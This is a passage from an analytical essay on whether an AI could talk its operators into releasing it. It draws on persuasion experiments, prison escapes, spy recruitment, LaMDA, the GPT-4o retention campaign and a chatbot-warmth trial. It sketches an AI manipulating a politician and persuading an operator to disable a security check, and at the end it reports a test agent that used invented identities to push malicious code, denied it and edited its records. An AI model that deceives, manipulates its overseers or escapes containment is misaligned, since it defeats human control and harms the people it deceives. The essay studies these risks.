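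However, fame may exaggerate skill. Most leaders known for their charisma rose to power once, in one country, when many people already wanted someone like them. Rasputin's influence over the Russian royal family owed a lot to the parents' belief that he could heal their haemophiliac son, and it didn't protect him from the nobles who murdered him. If thousands of ambitious people try and circumstances favour a few, the winners will look exceptionally gifted even when they aren't. Luck can't be the whole explanation, since Lenin and Hitler both described their plans in writing years before they took power. But we can't tell from their careers how much of their success someone equally skilled could repeat.

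The contest with debaters and canvassers gives a cleaner comparison, because everyone used the same medium for about the same time. The talent, training and research that separate coached elite debaters from unprepared online workers added only about 5 points on a 100-point scale, although the two groups took part in different experiments. Skill may matter less than we tend to think, or a 14-minute typed chat with a stranger may give skill little chance to make a difference. If the second explanation is right, Clinton might have done no better than the debaters.

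The AI was more persuasive still, so the best humans had not reached the limit even in this narrow setting. However, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports that the AI only tied with the coached debaters when it was restricted to human speed and length. The tie could mean that both sides were close to the most that a given number of words can achieve, or that the AI had just reached expert level and was still improving. Repeating the test with later models under the same restrictions would help settle this, because a clear win for the AI would show that experts are not near the limit.

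Another argument that persuasion can't go far beyond human skill is that evolution has already made people good at it. For a very long time, people who could win allies and partners probably had more children, while skill at proving theorems didn't have that effect. Humans may therefore be much closer to the limit in persuasion than in mathematics. But evolution should also have favoured listeners who were hard to exploit, so persuaders may be good only relative to the people they had to persuade. And neither persuaders nor listeners adapted to a speaker that writes 300 words a second. The argument is a reason to expect superhuman persuasion later than superhuman mathematics, but it doesn't rule it out.

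In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares apply the chess comparison more generally, according to Steven Adler's review. They argue that we can predict humans would lose to a superintelligence without knowing how, just as we can predict they would lose to Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human.

This argument is sound for chess, where both sides start with equal pieces. A strong program can give up a knight and still beat most people, but with only a king and two pawns against a full set, it would lose to a beginner. An AI with only a text channel also starts with a handicap, and nobody knows whether greater skill could overcome it. Adler also repeats the book's warning that engineers who fail to land a spacecraft can try again, whereas failing to control a superintelligence could kill everyone. That is a good reason to be careful while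 the limit of persuasion is unknown, but it isn't evidence about where the limit lies.

### What practice and size add

Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, doubted that an AI could quickly become skilled with people. In *Superintelligence*, a talk on his website Idle Words, he argued that the first advanced AI would have only humans to interact with, so it would have to develop at a human pace.

*Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, replies that an AI can learn from many people at once. It gives the example of a doctor who sees 20 patients a day, 250 days a year, for 20 years, which makes 100,000 visits. Britain's health service handles about that many in 3.6 hours, so a system trained on one year of its records would have the equivalent of about 50,000 years of medical experience. A popular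 chatbot could gain conversational experience just as fast.

Practice at conversation seems to bring only modest gains, though. The canvassers in the contest had typically had about 10,000 conversations, yet they moved listeners only about 2 points more than the unprepared online workers did, and no more than tournament winners with three hours of practice did. The canvassers were used to asking for money in person, so some of their experience may not have carried over to typed arguments about policy.

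AI systems have had more relevant practice. The model that picked draft replies in the Science study had learned from as many conversations as five or six canvassers have in their careers, but its choices made the replies only slightly more persuasive. It had learned only to choose between another model's drafts, though. A system that learned from the results to write better drafts might gain more.

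Practice improves persuasion slowly because each conversation reveals little. In Shen and colleagues' study, people's ratings moved up or down by about 16 points on average, which implies a standard deviation of about 20 if the changes follow a bell curve centred near zero. With that much variation, an AI comparing two approaches whose average effects differ by 5 points would need to try each on about 250 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. Detecting a 1-point difference would take about 6,300 people for each approach.

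A chatbot with millions of users could run the larger test in an afternoon. An AI that made ten requests a day to one small team would need more than three years, and the team would change its habits in the meantime. So MIRI's reply works for an AI that already talks to the public, but not for one that has been isolated from the start. Many developers use versions of the same model for public chatbots and internal agents, so an internal agent could start with what its public version had learned. That would mostly be what pleases users or keeps them talking, unless someone had trained the model to change users' decisions.

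Increasing model size also seems to bring diminishing returns in persuasion. In a 2025 experiment with 24 language models, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found that political messages from the largest models were barely more persuasive than those from models a tenth of their size. Most of the difference came from whether a model could write coherently and stay on topic, so a model that already does both reliably has no more to gain from improving at them.

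In the Science study, which used whole conversations, models trained with ten times as much computing power were about 1.6 points more persuasive on average. If that trend continued, a thousandfold increase would add about 5 points. Two versions of GPT-4o released seven months apart differed by more than 3 points, which the researchers attributed to post-training. An AI company could therefore make a model considerably more persuasive without making it larger, and may do so unintentionally.

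Tadepalli sees a clear upward trend in AI's persuasiveness. A 2025 analysis that pooled seven earlier studies found AI about as persuasive as humans on average, and by 2026 it was beating experts. Part of the rise probably comes from how researchers ran the tests, since the pooled results varied with the topic and the format (conversation or single message) as well as the model.

Trends like these can't rule out a jump in ability. They are based on small shifts in opinion caused by systems that may plan badly, as o3 did in Moore and colleagues' game. A system that learned to find out for itself what a listener knows and wants might suddenly become more persuasive, even if it hardly improved at writing arguments.

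### Persuading someone who doesn't want to

Cegłowski argued that intelligence gives little control over a creature that doesn't want to cooperate. In his better-known example, Stephen Hawking was far more intelligent than his cat and could have learned a great deal about feline behaviour, but he couldn't have talked it into its carrier if it didn't want to go. Cegłowski also recalled Australia's attempt to massacre emus in the 1930s, when the birds scattered and outlasted soldiers with machine guns on trucks.

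MIRI's main reply is that people, unlike cats, routinely act on abstract ideas and chains of reasoning, so speech can influence them in ways that it can't influence an animal. This is right, but understanding an argument doesn't make someone want what it recommends. MIRI also points out that, with enough time, Hawking could have conditioned the cat. If an owner leaves food in the carrier every day for a week, the cat may start walking in willingly.

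Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest, especially if the humans work in teams with simple automated tools (*AI as Normal Technology*, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They make the same prediction about forecasting events such as elections. They think that much of the error in both areas is unavoidable because the outcomes involve chance, and that humans are already close to the limit.

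The reasoning suits forecasting better than persuasion, because a persuader can change the odds of a decision without being able to predict it. Narayanan and Kapoor make the stronger point that participants in persuasion experiments typically report a belief, which requires no sacrifice, or give a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do voluntarily. Neither response shows that an AI could talk someone into a dangerous act.

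The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier offers historical evidence for a similar view in his book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). He argues that people judge what they hear by what they already believe and how much they trust the speaker. Most mass persuasion, from wartime propaganda to election campaigns, changes few minds that weren't already leaning that way. People do accept many false rumours, but mostly ones they never have to act on. An operator has to act on what an AI tells her about its own safety, so Mercier's evidence suggests she would be more careful with it than with political gossip.

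No 2026 experiment has tested the prediction properly. The contest with the debaters and canvassers measured only opinions and small donations to a popular charity. The closest test is the 2025 quiz in which Claude persuaded people to choose wrong answers, which cost them money, more often than paid human persuaders did. But the quiz takers, like victims of fraud, didn't know they were acting against their interests.

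Few people would knowingly ruin themselves because of a conversation, but a person with false beliefs may do so while trying to help herself. An operator who would never release an AI she knew to be dangerous might release one that she wrongly believes is safe. Her self-interest protects her only to the extent that she can check what the AI tells her.

The prediction is also hard to score. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that they don't know how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses such as limited patience. The debaters tied with the slowed-down AI but lost to the full-speed one, even after coaching from an automated tool, so whether trained humans kept up depends on how much allowance is made for their slowness. More data won't settle this, because the disagreement is about which standard to use. For an operator's safety, the result without allowances matters more, since a real AI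 may run at full speed.

### Offering people something they want

Damon Binder argues in *Persuasion as Market Making* (2026) that the easiest way to persuade someone to do something is to find an action that really benefits them and show them the evidence. An AI could be superhuman at finding actions that benefit both the other person and itself. Binder considers this kind of honest persuasion a lower bound on what AI could achieve, and any skill at manipulation would add to it.

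Binder's example is Lyndon Johnson's rise in the US Senate. The post of Democratic leader carried almost no formal authority, and the previous two leaders had lost their seats. Johnson treated all 203 committee seats as tradable and persuaded senators to swap, which got many of them onto committees they preferred. They knew they owed this to him. He also learned who needed campaign money and who needed help with a local project. Many senators disliked and distrusted him, but they kept dealing with him because they gained from it. Binder expects that an AI could keep track of what far more people want and find far more trades.

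An AI that works for a company can offer its operators real help in exchange for more access. It can fix the fault that is keeping an engineer at her desk at midnight, and perhaps fix it sooner with access to one more system. She doesn't need to be gullible to accept, because the benefit is real. Binder warns that each person can gain from accepting such a deal, even while preferring that the AI not become so powerful, because a person who refuses loses the benefit and does little to stop everyone else from accepting.

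However, Johnson's method needs a central position, and an AI with three operators and no network access has few trades to arrange. An employer can also change what is in an operator's interest. If she would be fired for granting access without approval, an early night is no longer a good deal. Binder suggests that competition between AIs could limit how much any one of them gains, but doubts that the competition would stay even, because an AI that finds better deals can use the proceeds to find more.

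Linch's definition excludes only unskilled bribery, so it probably covers arranging deals skillfully, though some people would hesitate to call any of this persuasion because the AI succeeds by being useful. If the definition does cover such deals, persuasion could almost certainly go far beyond human skill, because few people doubt that a much smarter AI could be much more useful than a human.

An AI could also earn trust by being useful and exploit it later. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* likens such an AI to an adviser who has usually been right, rather than a salesman with a pitch. It imagines a politician who once ignored an AI's warning about an infrastructure bill, after which the state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. Later the AI claims that a longtime human adviser is secretly undermining the politician. Over the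 next month, a think-tank report and a flood of constituents' emails seem to confirm this, but much of the material comes from the same AI. When the politician asks for the case against the claim, the AI gives only the weakest arguments.

The essay answers objections like Mercier's by arguing that the politician has a strong incentive to trust the AI in general, and so is more likely to believe one false claim among hundreds of accurate ones. It predicts that such an AI could convince most people of something "slightly crazy", such as the adviser's betrayal, but not that 1 + 1 = 3. Similarly, an AI might convince an operator that a working security check is broken and needs to be switched off.

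Rulers have always had clever advisers with their own aims, and have protected themselves by consulting several who disliked one another. This works less well if every adviser relies on the same AI, as in the politician's case. The essay suggests that even if two AIs openly disagreed, the politician might come to trust one of them too much. The essay also assumes an AI that outperforms humans at every job they can do remotely, and it leaves out most of the precautions a developer might take. No trial has followed people who relied on one AI for months and were then told something false that mattered to them. The eight-week experiment on basic income used a chatbot that rarely mentioned the subject, so it hardly tests whether long reliance on an AI makes people easier to persuade.

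### How much superiority would be enough?

Some people think the argument about a ceiling on persuasion matters less than it seems, because an AI would need only a small advantage over the best humans. Dictators have taken over countries with only human skills. An AI could back many ambitious people at once, drop those who failed and help those who made progress. It could also wait years for a crisis, as Lenin did.

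One reply is that people adapt. People who see a neighbour fall for a trick become harder to fool, whereas a software flaw can be exploited every time until someone fixes it. Rivals also resist anyone who is gaining power. Even determined users of AI can fail badly. Tadepalli gives the example of OpenAI's first report on covert influence campaigns, which described five campaigns, none scoring above 2 on a six-point scale of how widely they spread. Many of the people behind them had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was answering. They used much weaker models than those of 2026, though, and they struggled mainly to get attention, which an operator gives an AI as part of her job.

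Taking over a country is also far harder than getting out of a box. An AI as persuasive as a good professional could gain a lot by asking for small permissions from people who are inclined to agree. But even an AI somewhat more persuasive than Clinton might fail against a determined gatekeeper with no reason to hurry, since the best human persuaders often fail in such cases.

The order in which AI gains its abilities matters too. In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he expected AI to be capable of "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general ...". But after METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in November 2026 on how fast AI research was accelerating at Anthropic, Linch came to think superhuman persuasion was less likely to arrive before fully automated AI research.

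Slow feedback on persuasion supports Linch's view, because a computer can check code in seconds, while a persuader has to wait for real people to react. If Linch is right, an AI able to persuade a determined operator to free it would probably also be very good at finding flaws in software, and could escape without her help.

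## How often do people talk trained guards and assessors into releasing them?

How often people win over trained staff gives a baseline for an AI no cleverer than a person. Parole applicants try to convince a board that they are safe to release, some prisoners seek help from their guards, and intelligence officers try to recruit people who have promised to keep secrets. Unlike the gatekeepers in the AI-box games, these guards, assessors and officials are doing their jobs, and giving in can do real harm.

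### Parole boards

A parole board hears from prisoners who want to be released, and it has the authority to release them. It also has to judge whether their good behaviour in custody will last outside, much as a developer has to judge whether an AI that behaved well in testing will keep behaving well.

Porter, Ten Brinke and Wilson (2009), in *Crime Profiles and Conditional Release Performance of Psychopathic and Non-Psychopathic Sexual Offenders*, reviewed the files of 310 men in the Canadian federal prison system. They grouped the men partly by their ratings on the Psychopathy Checklist–Revised, which covers traits such as superficial charm, lying, lack of remorse and impulsiveness. Men with high ratings were about 2.5 times as likely as the others to get conditional release, which lets a prisoner serve part of a sentence in the community. Maclean's, in *Get out of jail early in Canada*,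 reports that the 90 men in the high-rating group were back in prison after about one year, compared with two for the rest.

Porter and colleagues concluded that psychopathic offenders are very good at persuading parole boards. But they inferred this from files and didn't watch any hearings. The men may instead have had better release plans, or they may have charmed the prison staff who wrote their reports long before the board met.

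Among 207 sex offenders at a treatment centre in Massachusetts, ratings for the checklist's interpersonal and emotional traits, which include charm and deceit, had no relationship with the parole boards' decisions. They should have predicted release if charm explains the Canadian result. Surprisingly, men with higher ratings for an impulsive, antisocial way of life had a better chance of gradual release. Among men who rated high on those traits, more charm and callousness went with a lower chance. Both results could be right, since the Canadian sample included many who had committed no sexual offence, but the Canadian figure is still weak evidence about how much a good talker can achieve.

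A parole board also expects to release some of the people it sees, so an applicant only has to look like one of the safer ones. An AI would be in a similar position if its developer planned to release a model and was deciding whether this one was ready. Its task would be harder with a gatekeeper who had been told to refuse everyone.

### Two escapes that needed the staff

Prison officers have no authority to let anyone out, so a prisoner has to get them to break the rules or trick them into opening a gate.

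In June 2015 two convicted murderers, Richard Matt and David Sweat, cut their way out of Clinton Correctional Facility, a maximum-security prison in New York State. Joyce Mitchell, a civilian who supervised them in the prison's tailor shop, had supplied hacksaw blades, and a guard had brought them tools inside frozen meat. Prison Legal News' *New York Prison Scrutinized, Employees Charged Following High-profile Escape* reports Mitchell's account that the men had enticed her into a fantasy of helping them escape. She admitted sexual contact with Matt and giving Sweat nude photographs of herself. She had an obvious reason to say the men led her astray, but her help is hard to explain without the relationship.

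Mitchell was also supposed to meet the men outside with a vehicle and a gun, but she backed out, even though they had already persuaded her to commit a serious crime. Without transport, they spent about three weeks in the woods before officers killed Matt and captured Sweat. An AI might not need further help once an operator had given it a password, so the operator's second thoughts would come too late to stop it.

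The state's Inspector General put most of the blame on management. According to Courthouse News' *Watchdog Slams Officials for NY Prison Escape* (2016), her report found that Sweat had worked under the prison on about 85 nights. Officers should have made more than 400 bed checks in that time, and any one of them could have exposed him. Officers at the front gate didn't search employees' bags. Managers had begun looking into the relationship between Mitchell and Sweat by February 2015, four months before the escape, but didn't interview relevant witnesses. The prisoners also knew their guards well enough to escape on a night when the officer on duty was one who skipped late checks.

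So Matt and Sweat had to win over very few people, because so many others weren't doing their jobs. Similar failures continued after the scandal. BTPM (2018) describes a later report by the Inspector General's office, prompted by another improper relationship between a prisoner and a civilian worker at Clinton in 2017. Surprise inspections at four state prisons found officers asleep on duty and open basement doors that staff should have locked.

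Grant Hardin escaped from a prison in Calico Rock, Arkansas, in May 2025 wearing a fake law-enforcement uniform. He spent six months planning, made the uniform with marker pens and spare laundry, and cut a badge from the lid of a can (Fortune, 2025). A tower guard unlocked the back gate without confirming who he was. Officials told the Associated Press that they had no evidence of anyone knowingly helping him. This social engineering required almost no understanding of the guard as an individual, since Hardin only had to look like someone allowed to leave.

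### Escapes are rare, but compromised staff are less so

These cases made the news because they are unusual. No one had escaped from Clinton before in its 150-year history, and Corrections1 reports that Hardin's escape was the first from Calico Rock in about 35 years.

Prisons in England and Wales held 87,342 people at the end of March 2026, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Offender management statistics quarterly* (2026). The ministry's *HMPPS Annual Digest 2025-26* (2026) records no escapes from inside a prison in the year to that date, though 14 people escaped from staff escorting them outside. It records no more than four escapes from inside in any year since 2005. At today's numbers, four would be about one for every 22,000 prisoners.

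The count of escapes includes prisoners who manipulate their way to an early release, for instance by impersonating another prisoner, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Guide to HMPPS Annual Digest 2025-26* (2026). Staff also released 192 people by mistake, typically because they had miscalculated a sentence or mislaid a document. Any undetected deception would be counted among these mistakes. Even so, error seems to free far more prisoners than persuasion does, and an AI could also gain access through someone's clerical error.

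American figures look much worse, but most of the escapes were from prisons with less security to overcome. *Frequency and Characteristics of Prison Escapes in the United States* (Culp, 2005) estimated that about 1.4% of prisoners escaped each year between 1988 and 1998. Minimum-security prisons accounted for 88.5% of the escapes.

Help from staff seems uncommon in the United States too. The United States Sentencing Commission's *Escape Offenses* covers 303 federal cases from 2023, mostly people who had left halfway houses or similar places. None of those sentenced received the extra penalty for prison or law-enforcement staff who assist an escape. These figures exclude state cases such as Mitchell's, but Jeff Mellow, a criminologist who studies escapes, also called help from staff "super rare" (quoted by the Crime and Justice Research Alliance, 2022).

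Prisoners win staff over for other purposes much more often. In the Ministry of Justice's *Prison Officers* (2026), an answer to a parliamentary question, a minister gave the number of officers in England and Wales whom the prison service had investigated over an inappropriate relationship with a current or former prisoner. There were 42 in the year to March 2025, and 23 faced a disciplinary charge. Russell Webster's *The latest prison and probation staffing figures* (2025) puts the number of full-time-equivalent officers at 22,534 that September, which allows a rough comparison:

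| England and Wales | Number at risk | Number of cases | Approximate rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escapes from inside a prison, year to March 2026 | 87,342 prisoners | 0 | None |
| Escapes from contractors' escorts, year to March 2026 | 589,420 journeys | 11 | 1 in 54,000 |
| Failures to return from temporary release, year to March 2026 | 404,005 releases | 51 | 1 in 7,900 |
| Officers disciplined over a relationship, year to March 2025 | 22,534 officers | 23 | 1 in 980 |
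| Officers investigated over a relationship, year to March 2025 | 22,534 officers | 42 | 1 in 540 |

At the last of these rates, a prison with 300 officers would have an investigation roughly every two years. The true rate of manipulation could be lower, because some allegations are false and some officers start the relationship themselves. It could also be higher, because the disciplinary figures leave out officers whom the service dismissed after a criminal conviction, and nobody can count the relationships that stay secret.

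Such numbers depend heavily on detection. Prisoners' Advice Service's *Number of prison and probation staff dismissed for misconduct doubles* (2025) reports that dismissals for misconduct of all kinds rose from 181 in 2022 to 397 in 2024. The ministry attributes the rise to a stronger anti-corruption unit catching more people. If that is right, the 2022 figure missed many cases, and the 2024 figure may still miss some.

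Training doesn't protect everyone. In August 2026 a court in Manchester sentenced two officers over relationships with a pair of brothers at HMP Buckley Hall. NWROCU's *Two Prison Officers Sentenced After Having A Relationship With Prisoner Brothers* (2026) notes that both women had received thorough training, including on corruption. Their case can't show how well the training works in general, because officers whose training led them to refuse an approach don't appear in court.

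Trained staff do give in, but they seldom free a prisoner, mainly because one officer can rarely do it alone. An officer who has fallen for a prisoner can bring him a phone, but colleagues still count him at night and control the other gates. For the argument about AI, these cases show that persuading someone is often possible, and that the attempt fails because that person's consent isn't enough.

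### Spies

Foreign intelligence services are a better comparison than prisoners for the persuader people fear an AI might become, because they have time, money and background information on the people they target, and can approach many targets.

Herbig's *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (2017) covers 209 Americans who committed espionage-related offences. Her figures for three periods add up to 207 people whose route into spying is known, of whom 120 volunteered and 87 were recruited. Foreign intelligence services recruited 57 of the 87, little more than a quarter of all 207, while friends recruited 22 and relatives 8.

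Herbig's team also judged each person's main motive from public sources. Money was the main motive for 102 of the 209. Another 52 acted out of loyalty to another country or cause, 27 out of resentment, usually about their treatment at work, and 19 to please someone. Blackmail or other coercion was the main motive for only five, all of whom began spying before 1980. This is mildly reassuring about the risk of an AI blackmailing an operator, for example by threatening to reveal an affair. But recruiters may avoid blackmail because a frightened target can report them, and an AI might be less careful.

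Some recruiters start by being useful. Tai Shen Kuo, a businessman in New Orleans, was building connections in China when a mutual friend introduced him to "a good person to know", who worked for the Chinese government. This man became Kuo's backer and encouraged him to sound out friends with government jobs about American policy towards China. Herbig lists money as Kuo's main motive, along with a wish to please, a desire for recognition and several others. An AI that helps an operator's career could build a similar relationship without threats or obvious tricks.

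None of this gives the success rate of recruitment attempts. Known spies are a tiny fraction of the millions of Americans who have held security clearances, but nobody outside the intelligence services knows how many people recruiters approached, or how many agreed and escaped detection. Volunteers may also be easier to catch than recruits, because many walk into or telephone a foreign embassy, and the FBI watches the embassies most likely to receive them. Recruits could therefore make up a larger share of undetected spies than of known ones. Even among the known spies Herbig studied, 56 had spied for five years or more.

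The large number of volunteers matters for AI because an organisation that worries only about persuasion would overlook them. An operator who is angry with her employer, or who has decided on her own that a system deserves to be free, might release it even if it doesn't understand her at all.

### Do prisons show that a human-level AI is easy to hold?

Some people answer the old argument that an AI could talk its way out of confinement by pointing to prisons. Guards are imperfect and many prisoners badly want to leave, yet hardly any talk their way out. They argue that an AI no more capable than a person shouldn't be especially hard to hold.

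The escape figures support this up to a point, but they make guards look more effective than they are, because many prisoners have little reason to try. Most prison sentences in England and Wales end in release, and someone with eight months left would be foolish to risk more time. An AI that wanted to be free might have no release date, and so more reason to try.

A bigger problem with comparing an AI to a prisoner is that a prisoner who has won over an officer still has to get past walls, cameras and other staff, whereas an AI may need only one person to open a connection or copy some files. Prisons are much worse at stopping information than at stopping escapes. In the same year that nobody escaped from a prison in England and Wales, staff recorded 11,916 incidents in which they found mobile phones. Visitors, drones and corrupt staff can all bring phones in, so these finds don't measure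 persuasion. Although a phone doesn't get a prisoner out of his cell, a network connection could give an AI most of what it would gain from release.

Police also catch most people who escape. Crime and Justice Research Alliance's *Jeff Mellow* describes a study of 503 American escapes in 2009. The authorities recaptured more than 92% of the escapees. An AI that had copied itself elsewhere would be far harder to recapture.

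AI operators have advantages that prison officers lack. They can store everything an AI types, whereas a prisoner can whisper to a guard without being recorded. They can pause the system while they think, or rerun a worrying conversation from a saved copy to see what else the AI could have said. An AI can't offer the physical contact that was part of Mitchell's relationship with Matt. But records help only if someone reads them and acts on them, and Clinton already had the warnings about Mitchell on file.

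Prisoners have years of close contact with staff and can learn their habits, but usually know little about the staff's lives outside work. An AI might know both and be more patient. It could also run as many copies, each talking to a different operator. If 1,000 operators gave in at the same rate as prison officers in England and Wales come under investigation, about two would do so each year. This is only an illustration, because operators and officers face different temptations. Running many copies also carries a risk for the AI, because one recorded attempt would be a reason to distrust every copy of the same model. Staff learn much less about other inmates when one prisoner tries to corrupt an officer.

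The prison comparison therefore supports using several independent barriers to contain an AI of roughly human ability, but it gives little reason to trust the staff to refuse. It is much weaker evidence about a far more intelligent AI, because no prison has ever held anyone that much cleverer than all of its guards.

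## What has happened when AI systems have influenced the people around them?

Most of the AI systems that have strongly influenced people so far show no sign of having planned it. A chatbot can win someone's sympathy simply because its developer trained it to hold pleasant conversations, and that person may then argue on its behalf. These cases matter for the argument that a much smarter AI could manipulate its operators into freeing it, because they show how much influence an AI can have without seeking it and what the AI gains from that influence.

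### An engineer who pleaded LaMDA's case

In 2022 Google asked one of its engineers, Blake Lemoine, to check whether LaMDA, a language model trained for conversation, used discriminatory language. According to Burtell and Woodside, he began to suspect while talking with LaMDA that it was sentient, meaning that it had feelings and experiences, and further conversations convinced him. His supervisor rejected the idea and put him on leave. Lemoine then made his case in public, and Google dismissed him that July.

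Nothing suggests that LaMDA set out to recruit Lemoine. Google didn't intend it to convince anyone that it was sentient, and Burtell and Woodside call the persuasion inadvertent. Language models tend to follow the direction their conversation partner sets. In the transcript Lemoine published, he told LaMDA he assumed it would like more people at Google to know that it was sentient, and LaMDA agreed. It could give that answer without knowing anything about him. But he had started the conversations to look for discriminatory language, so leading questions may not explain how he first came to suspect that LaMDA was sentient.

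Lemoine was an operator, since testing LaMDA was part of his job, but he didn't have the authority to give it more access. The people who had that authority disagreed with him, and the model gained only an advocate. Google released a version of LaMDA to the public the following year, in its chatbot Bard, but did so in response to competition from ChatGPT.

He resembles the volunteers among Herbig's spies more than the recruits, because he decided for himself that the system deserved help. The outcome might have been worse if he could have copied the model's weights and had thought it right to do so. But other people at Google also tested LaMDA, and none of them publicly went as far, so we can't infer much from this case about how often this would happen.

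Some companies want users to become attached to their chatbots. Burtell and Woodside describe Xiaoice, a companion chatbot that began at Microsoft, whose designers explicitly optimised it for long conversations. According to the company's own research, people texting each other average nine turns per conversation, while users of Xiaoice average 23. Its chief executive said that users commonly suspect a real person is typing the replies. The company, rather than the chatbot, pursued this influence because it wanted people to keep talking.

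### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Many users protested, some because they felt they had lost a friend, and within days the company restored the old model for paying subscribers. Sam Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had underestimated how much some of GPT-4o's qualities mattered to people. OpenAI withdrew the model from ChatGPT again in February 2026, after saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

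Eight months after GPT-4o was withdrawn, some of its users were still campaigning to bring it back. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, describes them filling Altman's online question session with pleas. In October one campaigner proposed that OpenAI publish the model's weights, without the training data or methods. He compared this to asking for a finished dish without the recipe.

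Published weights are hard to take back, so he was asking for more on GPT-4o's behalf than a single gatekeeper could grant by opening a network connection. OpenAI has kept the weights private. Other companies can still use GPT-4o in their own software, but OpenAI plans to end that access too on 14 January 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026).

There is no good evidence that GPT-4o pursued any of this. Its training may have encouraged attachment anyway, because developers train chatbots partly on which answers users prefer, and this can favour behaviour that makes people fond of a model even if the model has no aims about them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o too flattering. ChatGPT could also store facts about its users, so GPT-4o had some information about many of the people who missed it, but nobody has shown that this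 is why they missed it.

Some of the protest may have had little to do with attachment, since many of GPT-4o's users had built their work around the model. People can object to losing a useful tool without being under its influence. When OpenAI set a retirement date for GPT-5.6 in November 2026, users called the change "painful" and complained that its replacement was worse (Blake, 2026, *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*).

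GPT-4o gained about six more months in ChatGPT and no new permissions. Nobody at OpenAI had to become fond of the model, as the gatekeeper does in the usual story. The company had a commercial reason to listen to paying customers, and it withdrew the model again once few people were using it. An AI that did want to avoid being switched off could benefit from the same kind of customer pressure, but it would need a large public following, which an AI confined to a few operators wouldn't have.

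### A month with a warmer chatbot

We can't tell from the protests whether a chatbot's manner causes attachment, because people who want a companion may choose warmer chatbots. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested for a causal effect with a randomised trial at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the University of Oxford, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*.

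The researchers used a steering vector to change the manner of Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model. A steering vector is a pattern of numbers that can be added to a model's internal activity or subtracted from it. Adding this one made the model joke, express feelings, claim experiences of its own and show an interest in the user, while subtracting it made the model cold and formal. They varied the amount to make five versions, from very cold to very warm.

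They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to these versions and had them talk to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. A separate group of 1,506 people had one conversation and answered more questions a month later. Together the groups total 3,534 people, which Gausen rounded to 3,500 in her talk. Only the first group's data show how feelings changed with repeated use. The ratings of how engaging and likeable the model was come from 1,996 people in that group.

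| What participants in the month-long trial reported (0–100 scales) | Warm versions compared with cold ones | What happened over the month |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is engaging | 7.4 points higher | The lead shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| The AI is helpful | No clear difference | The gap stayed about the same |
| Feeling understood by the AI | 10.3 points higher | Fell for all versions, faster for warm ones |
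| Sadness when conversations ended | 6.0 points higher | Rose for all versions, faster for warm ones |
| The AI is more a friend than a tool | 14.5 points higher | Little change after the first week |
| Wanting AI companionship in future | 5.8 points higher | Measured only at the start and end |
| AI seems conscious | 11.0 points higher | Measured only at the end |
| AI really is conscious | 4.9 points higher | Measured only at the end |

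People found the warm versions less engaging as the weeks passed, yet became sadder about each conversation ending. Kirk and colleagues compare this to habits in which people want something more while enjoying it less. But the changes were small. Ratings of the warm versions fell by only about 3 points over the month. Their lead over the cold versions also shrank because ratings of the cold ones rose. Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access. Participants also felt less understood over time, so only some signs of attachment grew.

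Some participants reacted more strongly than the averages suggest. About 23% came to want the AI more while liking it less. There was about one extra person with this pattern for every 23 who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, and one extra for every 11 when the conversations were also about personal and emotional subjects.

At the end of the study, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% did. The odds of this were about twice as high as in the study where people had a single conversation. But the researchers hadn't randomly assigned people to the two studies, so other differences could explain part of the gap.

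The model needed very little information about people to have these effects. Some participants talked to versions that had access to their earlier conversations, and they clearly noticed this. But the memory made almost no difference to how much they liked the AI, and only slightly affected whether they thought of it as a friend. Among versions without memory, warm ones still seemed much more personalised than cold ones. An operator might therefore feel that an AI knows her well when it is only friendly.

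People became most attached to a moderately warm version of the model, which scored 0.5 on a scale from 0 (the unaltered model) to 1 (the warmest version). The warmest version put some people off. The typical model released in 2025 scored about 0.3, so developers were already fairly close to the level of warmth that produced the most attachment.

The results on consciousness are the most relevant to Lemoine. A month with a warm version of the AI moved participants slightly towards believing that AI is conscious, though most still didn't believe it. A single conversation had no clear effect. Someone who believes that an AI can suffer has a moral reason to help it, whether or not it asks. The trial didn't test whether anyone would act on such a belief, because the AI never requested anything and participants had nothing to grant.

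The trial's participants also weren't operators. An engineer may spend all day with an AI agent, rather than the participants' ten minutes, which could make her more attached to it. But she would mostly discuss faulty code, which might make her less reliant on it, since participants who talked about politics relied on the AI less than those who talked about their feelings. Nobody has run a comparable trial with people who supervise AI systems at work.

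### The agent that invented its own supporters

In July 2026 an AI agent tried to deceive a person into approving something harmful, although nobody had told it to deceive anyone. This happened during AISI's tests of AI models' cyberattack abilities, in which agents had to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. AISI ran 122 of these tests with seven models. Its *Incident Report* describes 19 actions that agents took outside their task in 10 of the runs, including some aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

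Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs, or about one in five, though most of the 17 actions came from one agent.

That agent mistook an unrelated software project for part of the test. It submitted a harmful change to the project's code and used several invented identities to press the maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, to approve it. The maintainer refused. When someone else warned publicly that the code was malicious, the agent denied it and edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

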